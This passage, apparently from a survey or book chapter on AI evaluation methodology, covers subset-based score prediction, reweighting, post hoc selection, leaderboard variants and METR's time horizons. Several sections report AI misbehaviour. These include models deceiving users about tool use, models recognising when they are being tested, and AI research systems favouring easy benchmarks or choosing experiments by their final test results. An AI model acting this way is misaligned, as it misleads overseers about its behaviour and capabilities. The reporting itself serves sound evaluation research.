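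The regression fails because it pulls its predictions towards the earlier models' scores. Suppose those models averaged 50%, and the regression predicts 50 plus 0.6 times the distance between a model's subset score and 50. A model that scores 60% on the subset gets a prediction of 56%. This is sensible for a model like the earlier ones, because luck explains much of the variation in scores on 50 items. But a model that can solve 90% of the items, and scores 90% on the subset, gets a prediction of only 74%. More items barely help the regression. With 200 items, its error for stronger models was still 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell to 2.0.

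The last method in the table is augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW. (The "propensity" in its name is an item's chance of selection, not a tendency in behaviour.) It starts from the plain average on the sampled items and corrects for how easy those items are:

estimate = sample average + u × (predicted average on the other items − predicted average on the sample)

Here u is the share of the benchmark that the model has not taken. The predictions come from a regression that uses earlier models' results on each item. Suppose a model takes 50 of 1,000 items and solves 80% of them, and the regression predicts 78% for those 50 and 72% for the other 950. The estimate is 80 + 0.95 × (72 − 78) = 74.3%. If both predictions were 10 points too low, the estimate would be the same, so the method still works when a new model beats both predictions by the same amount.

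Zhang and colleagues found that AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the held-out models were stronger, but the gain was modest and nearly disappeared with 200 items. Using 100 random items without correction gave an error of 3.1 points, which was lower than the error from 50 items with the correction.

Nearly all the methods except plain random sampling also tended to do worse on models unlike the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues measured likeness by agreement beyond chance:

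similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each solve 80% of the items independently, both succeed or both fail on 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5, because 84% is halfway between 68% and 100%. An evaluator can estimate this similarity from the items a new model has already taken, and run more of the benchmark if it is low.

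Weights seem to carry over more easily to a new family of models than to more capable models. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, chose questions that were informative about the full score and did not duplicate one another, then fitted a regression. Their method generally remained the best when they held out whole families, though its lead shrank. A correction similar to AIPW did better when they held out stronger models. They advise against using such subsets on models much better or worse than those in the fit, since a very strong model may pass every question in the subset.

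Rankings hold up better than scores, because an equal error for every model leaves their order unchanged. Ndzomga found this pattern with AI agents on eight benchmarks. An agent's score depends on its scaffold, the software that handles tools, memory and retries, so he also held out whole scaffolds. These are averages over several ways of choosing tasks:

| Agents held out | Rank correlation | R² for scores |
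|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Each new submission | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| A random 20% | 0.86 | 0.46 |

Ndzomga attributes the loss in score prediction to distribution shift, but the lowest R² came from random splits. Seven of the eight benchmarks had only 13 to 38 agents each, so a fifth of a benchmark's agents is only three to eight, and R² is unstable in groups that small. The finding that rankings were stable is safer to rely on than the score prediction results.

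The most reliable way to choose tasks was to keep those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. Tasks chosen this way can go out of date, because a task that half of last year's agents could solve may be trivial for all of this year's. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark occasionally, and choosing new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75 or capability rises sharply. The longest series in the study covers only three and a half months. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, also recommends refreshing subsets and checking them on newly released models.

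Bean and colleagues choose items by annotation, which removes one problem, but a regression fitted to weak models would still underestimate strong ones.

### Reweighting towards a known mix

Sometimes the tasks stay the same and only their proportions change. If the evaluator knows the new proportions, importance weighting can correct for the difference. Each item gets the weight

w = share of its condition in the target / share of its condition in the test

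Suppose a test has 90 short tasks and 10 long ones, but the target has equal numbers of each. Each short task gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and each long one gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. A model that solves 90% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones has a plain average of 85% and a reweighted score of 65%.

The correction costs precision, because ten items now carry half the score. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

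effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights here add up to 100 and their squares add up to about 278, so the effective sample size is 10,000 / 278 = 36. For this target, the 100 items carry about as much information as 36 items in the right proportions. If the test had 99 short tasks and one long one, its 100 items would carry the same amount of information as four items in the right proportions.

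The formula assumes that results on both kinds of task are equally variable. For the model above, the loss is greater because its results vary more on the long tasks, and the test has few of them. Its reweighted score has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for a test with 50 tasks of each kind. Adding 40 long tasks would improve the estimate far more than any change to the weights.

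When the test has no long tasks, the formula divides by zero. The short tasks, which make up half of the target, contribute 45 percentage points to the model's score. Its success rate on long tasks could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall score could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. An evaluator could assume that long tasks resemble short ones, but the results can't support that assumption.

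Reweighting also assumes that, within each condition, the model succeeds as often in the test as in use. If the long tasks in the test come with tidy instructions and real long tasks do not, the score will be wrong even if the proportions are right, and only results from real use can reveal the error.

### Comparing predictions with real use

OpenAI has made such a comparison for its models' behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model and cut each one off after a user's message. They had a new model write the next reply, then used AI graders to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After the new model's release, they ran the same graders on its real conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before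 looking at the real rates.

They compared the simulated conversations with a more traditional test, made of prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulated conversations predicted the direction of change correctly in 92% of cases and the prompts in 54%. The prompts covered only disallowed content. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, the simulated conversations were right in 84% of cases.

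Predicting that nothing would change from the previous model was much more accurate than predicting from the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, it was about as accurate on average as the simulation, mainly because many rates hardly changed. The simulation came closer for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates did change.

Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, a 21-fold difference.

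To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own users in the simulated environment. The model and the mix of conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap from the real rates had to come from the environment. This gap explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so reweighting the conversations would not have fixed the 21-fold error.

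Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's conversations with users. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Predictions based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but they identified the better of two models only 64% of the time. Even the private data left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the predictions do not cover those uses.

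Rare but serious failures are harder to predict. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong, then using weights to correct for the oversampling. This has the same limit as before, because if a new model can do things no earlier model could, the old conversations may contain nothing that triggers the new risk.

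### When a model can recognize the test

A test can have the right tasks in the right proportions and still mislead if models behave differently when they know they are being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. It seems to have recognised the tests from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

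Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's own reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. These rates don't measure how much noticing an evaluation changed the model's behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model may notice a test without mentioning it, so the lower rates are not fully reassuring.

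What to fix depends on why the model is suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the simulated environment. If real users also make odd requests, a model will be suspicious of those requests in real use too, so the test still represents its behaviour. An unrealistic file system or a fake email address is a worse problem because real users' systems do not have them.

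To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs test and real transcripts of the same kinds of task. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models can spot evaluations, has 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Agents are involved in 98 of the test transcripts and 145 of the real ones. A judge that called every agent transcript real and every chat transcript a test would be right 62% of the time without noticing anything artificial. Comparing agent transcripts only with agent transcripts, and chats only with chats, removes that shortcut.

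## Guarding against choices made after seeing the results

A held-out test is fair only if the evaluator settled everything else before seeing its results. An evaluator who dislikes the result on the held-out models, changes the weights and tests again has started fitting the weights to those models. Post hoc selection, which means choosing conditions, weights or analyses after seeing the results they produce, can happen at almost every step:

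| Choice | How the results can influence it |
|---|---|
| Tests | Dropping a benchmark because the new model did badly on it |
| Items | Checking the answer key only for items the new model failed |
| Prompts | Rewording the instructions until the new model does well |
| Weights | Giving coding more weight after seeing good coding scores |
| Exclusions | Counting time-outs as failures for one model and as missing data for another |
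| Model variants | Testing several versions and publishing only the best score |
| Statistical model | Fitting one ability or several, whichever gives a clearer lead |

Choices made after seeing the results can bias a comparison even when the evaluator acts in good faith. Suppose an evaluator rereads the 12 items that a new model failed, finds that the model was right and the answer key wrong on three of them, and corrects the key. Each correction is justified, but the evaluator didn't reread the items that a rival model failed, which may have just as many wrong keys. The new model therefore gains three items from a check that the rival didn't get.

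Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis, if different data would have led to a different one. American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* makes the same point about p-values. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. It is not valid when the details of the analysis depend on the data.

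An evaluator can usually choose among many reasonable set-ups. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice items under 26 set-ups, which differed in the order of the answer options, the prompt format and the way of reading the model's answer. One model's score ranged from 31% to 89%. Four models came first under at least one set-up, although two of them did so under only one, with leads of one item and three items.

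Parupudi's claim that all 26 set-ups are equally defensible is debatable. In the original option order, for example, the first option was correct for all 679 TruthfulQA items. But every set-up resembles published practice, and an honest evaluator could have picked any of them.

### How much the best of several tries inflates a lead

Suppose models L and M are equally good on every test, and the standard error of their measured difference is 2 points. If the evaluator fixes one weighting in advance, L's lead will average zero over many repetitions. If the evaluator instead tries ten weightings with independent errors and publishes the one that is best for L, the published lead will average 3.1 points. This is because the largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 2 = 3.1.

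A common test accepts a lead as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Here that takes a lead of 3.3 points. The more weightings the evaluator tries, the more often two equal models will appear to differ:

| Independent tries | Average published lead | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 23% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 40% |
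| 27 | 4.0 | 75% |

Real weightings usually share data, which makes the bias smaller. If L was lucky on the coding items, it benefits under every weighting that includes them. Each measured lead therefore contains a shared error, which is the same under all ten weightings, and an error of its own. By choosing among weightings, the evaluator can pick a favourable error of the second kind but can't change the shared one. If the leads have a correlation of ρ with one another, then

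average published lead = 1.54 × 2 × √(1 − ρ)

This gives a gain of 2.2 points when the leads under different weightings have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.0 point when the correlation is 0.9. If two tests have independent errors of equal size, the leads under weights of 50/50 and 60/40 have a correlation of 0.98, so trying small changes to the weights gains very little. The correlation is zero if one weighting uses only the first test and the other uses only the second.

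This arithmetic accounts only for luck. If one model is better at short tasks and the other at long ones, as with models A and B at the start, an evaluator can change which model leads by choosing the weights, even if every score is exact. A larger test would reduce the luck but would not prevent this.

### Publishing the best of several hidden variants

A developer who tests several versions of a model and publishes the best score gets the same kind of advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tracked anonymous models on Chatbot Arena, where users' votes decide the ranking, and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

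Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see what repeated entries could gain. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers acknowledge that many of them worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed several of the findings. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. But a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. LMArena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it fades to zero as users cast new votes.

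New votes help because they arrive after the developer has chosen the model. Pooling 3,000 old votes that were 11 points too favourable with 3,000 new ones would still leave about 5.5 points of bias. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers can still test several private variants, and scores from before release are marked as preliminary until there are enough post-release votes. Singh and colleagues had also asked for every score to be published and for a limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

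Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many hidden tries it would take before a published lead was no longer statistically significant. They examined 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers on an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Even before any correction for hidden tries, 391 were not significant at the 5% level. The median lead was only 0.17 standard errors, so hidden selection hardly matters for most of these comparisons, because the scores were already too close to separate the models.

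The model in first place led by 2.61 standard errors. Luck alone produces such a lead about 0.45% of the time in a single try. With 11 tries, the chance is at most 11 × 0.45%, or about 5%, so the claim holds with up to 11 hidden variants, however similar they are. This method, the Bonferroni correction, is too strict when the variants are similar. In an example by Yang and Chen, 27 related variants needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores were correlated.

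The first-place claim would still hold with 27 hidden variants only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or at least 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. Yang and Chen measured 12 public model families, and in each one the least similar pair had a correlation of 0.79 or lower. A developer's private variants could be more alike, but outsiders cannot check this.

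The correlation also depends on how the leaderboard weights its benchmarks. In one family of five variants, the correlation was 0.90 when all items counted equally. It fell to 0.46 when two benchmarks counted equally, because the smaller one, with 1,319 items against 14,042, contributed 91% of the chance variation in the average. When Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the larger benchmark, rather than single items, as the random units, the correlation rose to 0.92. The accuracy of the correction therefore depends on the assumptions about where the noise comes from.

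### The winner's curse in prompt tuning

Developers often search automatically for the prompt that gets the best results from a model. If they report that prompt's score on the same items they used to choose it, the score is likely to be too high, an effect known as the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect with 11 models, two prompt-search methods, four search budgets, and the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro.

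Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has finished and the shortlist of prompts can no longer change. It works on items that the search did not use:

1. Split the items at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to set a weight for each prompt, with higher weights for better scores.
3. Score the weighted mix of prompts on the second half.
4. Repeat with ten different splits and average the results.

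SIREN then randomly reweights the items many times to get a confidence interval. The interval accounts for how each item can affect both the choice of prompts and their final scores.

The best prompt's score on all the items averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a common reference, depending on the subject and the search method. SIREN's results stayed within 0.2 points of the reference. However, the reference uses SIREN's own rule for mixing prompts, which favours SIREN. That rule gives prompts with accuracies of 40% and 30% weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist. The best prompt may really be better than that average, and a developer would normally use only the best one.

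Another of the methods tested gives a better estimate of the bias. It picks the best prompt on one half of the items, scores it on the other half, and averages over repeated splits. Its scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the usual method's. This gap may slightly overstate the bias, because a choice based on half the items is less reliable. Even so, when the true difference between a new prompt and the old one is small, a bias of under one point can determine whether the new one seems better.

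### When AI systems choose the tests

AI research systems can try many analyses quickly. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two such systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, would choose easy benchmarks. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so that neither system could know the task from its training data, and made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. Each system had to choose four. The dataset names didn't indicate difficulty, but in one condition the system also saw the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones.

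When The AI Scientist v2 could see the previous scores, 47.1% of the datasets it chose came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When it could not, the share was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected by chance. These figures cover only the roughly one-third of its 1,000 research plans in each condition that named any datasets. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but it took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice.

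Both systems chose their datasets before running their own methods, so this experiment shows a preference for easy tests rather than a search for tests on which their methods had done well. A second experiment comes closer to testing for choices made after seeing the results. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments and asked which one it would carry forward. They then reversed the order of the final test results without changing the training and validation results. A researcher should ignore the final test results at this stage, so the choice should have stayed the same.

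| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst-trained experiment about half the time. Both systems are from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

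Choices made after seeing the results are hard to detect in a finished paper. An AI auditor that saw only the papers identified four kinds of fault, including this one, with 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When it also saw the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%, though it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

Human reviewers have similar trouble. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had already studied, and reproduced 72% of the ideological gap between the human teams' estimates. The agents' reports reached opposite conclusions, yet 78% of them received approval from a majority of the expert reviewers.

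### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to write the plan down before seeing any results, which researchers call preregistration. For a weighted score, the plan should name the claim, the models, the items, the prompts, the weights, the exclusion rules and the statistical test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) also fixed its pass criteria and the scripts that judged the answers in advance, because criteria written in ordinary language are easy to reword later.

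Registering a plan in advance limits the evaluator's flexibility. If a planned item turns out to be broken, the evaluator has to report the result with and without it. A plan also proves little if its author could already have run the test, and anyone can run an existing model many times before registering a plan.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the plan and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried this on two tasks with known answers. One was to estimate how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, presumably none. When a set-up produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce it on the next model in 73.9% of cases for one task and 72.7% for the other. In a preregistered test on a new model, six of seven such set-ups did not reproduce the false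 finding.

Some of the false findings may have been chance results that would have disappeared anyway. In the second task, judging which of two days' food had fewer calories, a result counted as a false finding if it was 3 points above the true rate, but the standard error with 100 pairs of days is about 5 points. The method also requires evaluators to wait for a new model and accept the first eligible one, so it suits a claim about a test or a set of weights better than a comparison between two models that a buyer can already use.

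A sealed final test set protects against choices that nobody wrote down. The evaluator explores on some of the items and opens the rest only after making every other choice. Sealing half the items multiplies the standard error of the final result by 1.4, for example from 2 points to 2.8. The sealed items can be used only once, because an evaluator who tries ten weightings on them can again choose the best of ten. The result can also depend on how the items happen to be split. In the prompt-tuning study, results from a single split differed from SIREN's reference by 1.2 to 2.2 points on average.

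Cross-validation uses the data more fully. Suppose an evaluator has customer ratings for 50 models and wants to choose 100 items and fit weights to them. The evaluator sets aside ten models, chooses the items and fits the weights using the other 40, and predicts the ratings of the ten. The evaluator then repeats this for each of the other groups of ten, so that every model gets a prediction. The items have to be chosen again in every round, as in Ndzomga's study of AI agents.

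Nested selection of this kind takes about five times as much computing here. It also tests the selection procedure rather than one set of weights, since each round may choose different items. The final weights are fitted to all 50 models and are not tested separately.

Finally, the evaluator can widen the intervals to allow for the number of tries. In the example with ten weightings, Bonferroni's correction raises the lead needed from 3.3 points to 5.2. This makes it more likely that the evaluator will miss real differences. If L were truly 5 points better than M, a single planned test would detect the difference about 80% of the time, but the corrected test would detect it only about 47% of the time. The evaluator must also count every try, including abandoned ones. The correction is reasonable for a small number of planned comparisons, but for an open-ended search, collecting new data is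 usually better than using a very strict threshold.

### Room for exploration

Strict plans can keep evaluators from using what they learn by looking at results. Evaluators find broken items, prompts that models misread, and conditions that nobody had thought to separate. Ignoring these findings to follow a plan would often produce a worse test.

Researchers can keep exploring and guard against this problem by confirming their findings on other data. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that check code for security flaws, uses separate data for development and testing, and fixes its hypotheses before the confirmatory phases. It does this because researchers can vary prompts without limit, which is true of most AI evaluations. Thomas and colleagues used existing models for their pilot work and the first eligible new model for the confirmatory test. They labelled the results from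 five later models exploratory.

Suppose an evaluator notices that a model fails mainly on items with long tables and decides to make these a separate condition. The pattern is a useful exploratory finding, but to claim that the model is weak on long tables, the evaluator should write new items of this kind and test the model on them. A developer needs this second step before advertising a result, but may not need it to decide what to work on next week.

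One person or agent can also make the choices while another produces the results. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI agents to test how well the main findings of 324 finance papers hold up under other reasonable analyses. The agents that prepared the data could not estimate the effect under study, and one agent fixed the list of alternative analyses before any agent ran them.

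### Reporting how much depends on the weights

Even weights fixed in advance involve judgement, so readers need to know whether other reasonable weights would change the conclusion. The simplest way to show this is to repeat the ranking under several reasonable weightings. The evaluator should choose these in advance too, because near-identical weightings will make any ranking look stable.

*FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing financial tasks, combines nine measures. The top three of its 13 models stayed the same when the researchers left out any one measure. AI judges provide six of the nine measures and so two-thirds of the weight, but giving the judged and computed groups half the weight each hardly changed the order.

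Other checks show that only part of a ranking is robust. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how much a model's style shifts with the prompt, reports that the same four models ranked highest under every rule tried, but that the order of the top three is an artefact of the weights. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests AI models as stand-ins for survey respondents, statistical baselines fitted to the same sample beat every AI model under every weighting, but whether the best AI model beat a baseline fitted to other respondents depended on the weights.

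When a score has only two components, the evaluator can show the results under every possible weighting. *LivingArena* (2026) scores models on writing questions for other models and on answering other models' questions. GPT-5.5 stayed first as the weight on writing questions rose from 0 to 1. One DeepSeek model ranked second when only answers counted, but fifth once writing questions had a quarter of the weight.

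For two models, a single number can replace the whole series. Suppose one model leads by *a* points on the first condition and trails by *b* points on the second. The ranking flips when the first condition has the weight

w* = b / (a + b)

A model that leads by 6 points on coding and trails by 2 on writing is ahead overall if coding has more than 25% of the weight. A buyer who would give coding at least half the weight doesn't need to settle on an exact figure. But if the true gap in writing could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points, the weight at which the models tie could be anywhere from 14% to 33%, so a buyer who gives coding 30% can't be sure which model is better. With more than two conditions, the evaluator can report the smallest change from the planned weights that would put another model first.

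Small leads also need to be checked against different choices of items. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) examined leads of up to one percentage point between models from different families. On four of five benchmarks, targeted changes to the mix of items reversed these leads more often than comparable random changes did, although the overall rankings stayed stable.

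When there are too many reasonable analyses to list, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* suggests sampling them with AI agents and reporting an "m-value", the probability that a plausible analysis would give a claim at least as extreme as the published one. If 6 of 200 sampled analyses gave model L a lead at least as large as the published lead, the m-value would be 3%. A low m-value is a warning that most analysts would have reported a weaker result, whereas a low p-value usually counts in favour of a finding. The m-value depends on which analyses the agents consider plausible, so it is better used to raise questions about a result than to pass or fail it.

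METR has published a sensitivity analysis for its time-horizon measure, but many leaderboards publish only a final score.

### Evaluation Cards

Readers can't check any of this without a record of what the evaluator did. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format that combines information about the benchmark, the test run and the model. The format identifies each score at five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite index if there is one, the benchmark, a subset of its items, and the scoring rule. For example, a score of 99.4% "on MATH" is recorded as accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. A reader can then see that another "MATH" score came from different items.

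The framework behind the cards also covers preregistration, held-out items and pilot runs. Reuel and colleagues limited the public tool to what evaluators normally publish, and left commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems, because evaluators have rarely kept up with long forms they must fill in by hand. A complete card may therefore not show how many weightings its author tried.

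When Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organization had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

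For a weighted score, an evaluator could also report the weights, the date they were fixed, the alternatives tried and the weights at which the ranking would change. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards publish how many variants a developer tested and how the developer fixed that set before seeing any scores. They warn that a declared number proves little by itself, since nobody outside the company can confirm it. Dated logs of every run would make the number easier to check.

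## A worked case: measuring AI by how long tasks take people

METR's time horizon expresses an AI model's test results as a length of human work. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the model has about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since published its data, code and several accounts of the measure's weaknesses, so outsiders can follow most of its decisions. The version examined here, Time Horizon 1.1, dates from January 2026 and has 228 tasks.

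### The claim and the tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon more narrowly than many headlines suggest. A horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work on its own. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and scored automatically, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, though someone who already knew the project might need much less.

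A task also has to be one piece of work that people can't easily divide, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The pool combines 66 very short tasks, 157 from a collection called HCAST and 5 long AI-research problems from RE-Bench. METR sorts them into 79 families of similar tasks, with 1 to 20 tasks in each.

### Timing people

Each task is annotated with the time it takes a person. METR typically had about four professionals attempt a task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people took one, two and four hours, the geometric mean would be the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary mean would be two hours and 20 minutes. Thomas Kwa, who helped create the measure at METR, estimates that using ordinary means would raise the average times by about 25%.

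*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used expert estimates instead. METR relied on these estimates most for the longest tasks, with human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more.

Both kinds of value are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert values within a factor of four.

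METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But if someone gives up after six hours, the task would probably have taken them longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, took failed attempts into account and got horizons 28% to 47% longer.

### From results to a horizon

METR runs each model on every task several times. It first chooses the software around the model, such as its tools, on a small set of development tasks, and then moves to a larger, separate test set. People review the runs in which the model may have cheated. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

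p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope. This is the IRT curve with the logarithm of human time in place of estimated difficulty. A model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 50% chance for a one-hour task and a 20% chance for a four-hour task.

The horizon for any other success rate q is

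horizon = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

This model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes. With a slope of 0.5, its 80% horizon would be under four minutes, although its 50% horizon would still be an hour.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it had an even chance overall of completing tasks that take people that long, but its chance of success varied from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

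Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and gives no information about reliable performance. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate. Kwa agrees that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. He estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, more than the whole pool contains.

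### How much a family counts

Similar tasks partly repeat the same evidence, so METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. Take a family of 16 tasks beside a family of one. Each of the 16 gets a weight of 1/4, which makes 4 in total, and the single task gets a weight of 1. Suppose a model solves 12 of the 16 tasks and fails the single one:

| Weighting | Weight of each of the 16 tasks | Influence of the two families | Weighted success rate |
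|---|---|---|---|
| By task | 1 | 16 to 1 | 71% |
| METR's square-root rule | 1/4 | 4 to 1 | 60% |
| By family | 1/16 | 1 to 1 | 38% |

Weighting by task estimates how likely the model is to solve a task drawn at random from the pool, while weighting by family estimates how likely it is to solve a task from a family drawn at random. Neither estimate applies to a programmer's real work unless the pool contains tasks or families in the same proportions as that work.

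The square-root rule is a compromise between the two questions and answers neither exactly. It has a better justification as a way to avoid counting evidence twice. If results on any two tasks in a family have a correlation of ρ, then n tasks carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. For 16 tasks with a correlation of 0.2, this comes to 4, the same as METR's total weight. With a correlation of 0.6 it would be 1.6, and equal weights for families would be closer to the mark.

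For these results, the choice matters little. When METR dropped the family weights altogether, the horizons changed by less than 10%.

### Testing other curves on held-out families

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public results for 26 models. Their first alternative replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that can rise at different rates but never fall.

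Their second alternative also estimates each task's difficulty from the models' results. It allows a task, or a whole family of tasks, to be harder or easier than its length suggests. It then estimates from the results how similar the tasks in a family are, so it doesn't need a square-root rule.

The second alternative also accounts for repeated runs tending to have the same outcome. If runs were independent, a model's runs on a task would all have the same outcome about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%, so eight runs of one task give much less information than eight independent results would.

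Nguyen and Fithian compared the curves on four scores by cross-validation, leaving out about a fifth of the 79 families each time. The Brier score and the log score assess the predicted probabilities, and the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The other two scores assess the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For the 80% horizon, a failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8, and a success on a longer task adds 0.2. The expected penalty is lowest when the horizon is at the task length where the model's true success rate is 80%.

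They calculated each of the four scores under three weightings (by task, by family and by METR's square-root rule), which makes 12 comparisons. Both alternatives did better on all 12 than the baseline, a version of METR's curve with the same slope for every model. The baseline itself did better than METR's original curve on 11 of the 12.

The new curves do better under all three weightings, so their advantage is not limited to a few large families. But the 12 comparisons reuse the same results, so they are far from independent. For most individual models, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

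### Where human time says little about difficulty

Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI models on average. A straight line cuts through the flat stretch, so its estimates for these models are inaccurate. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

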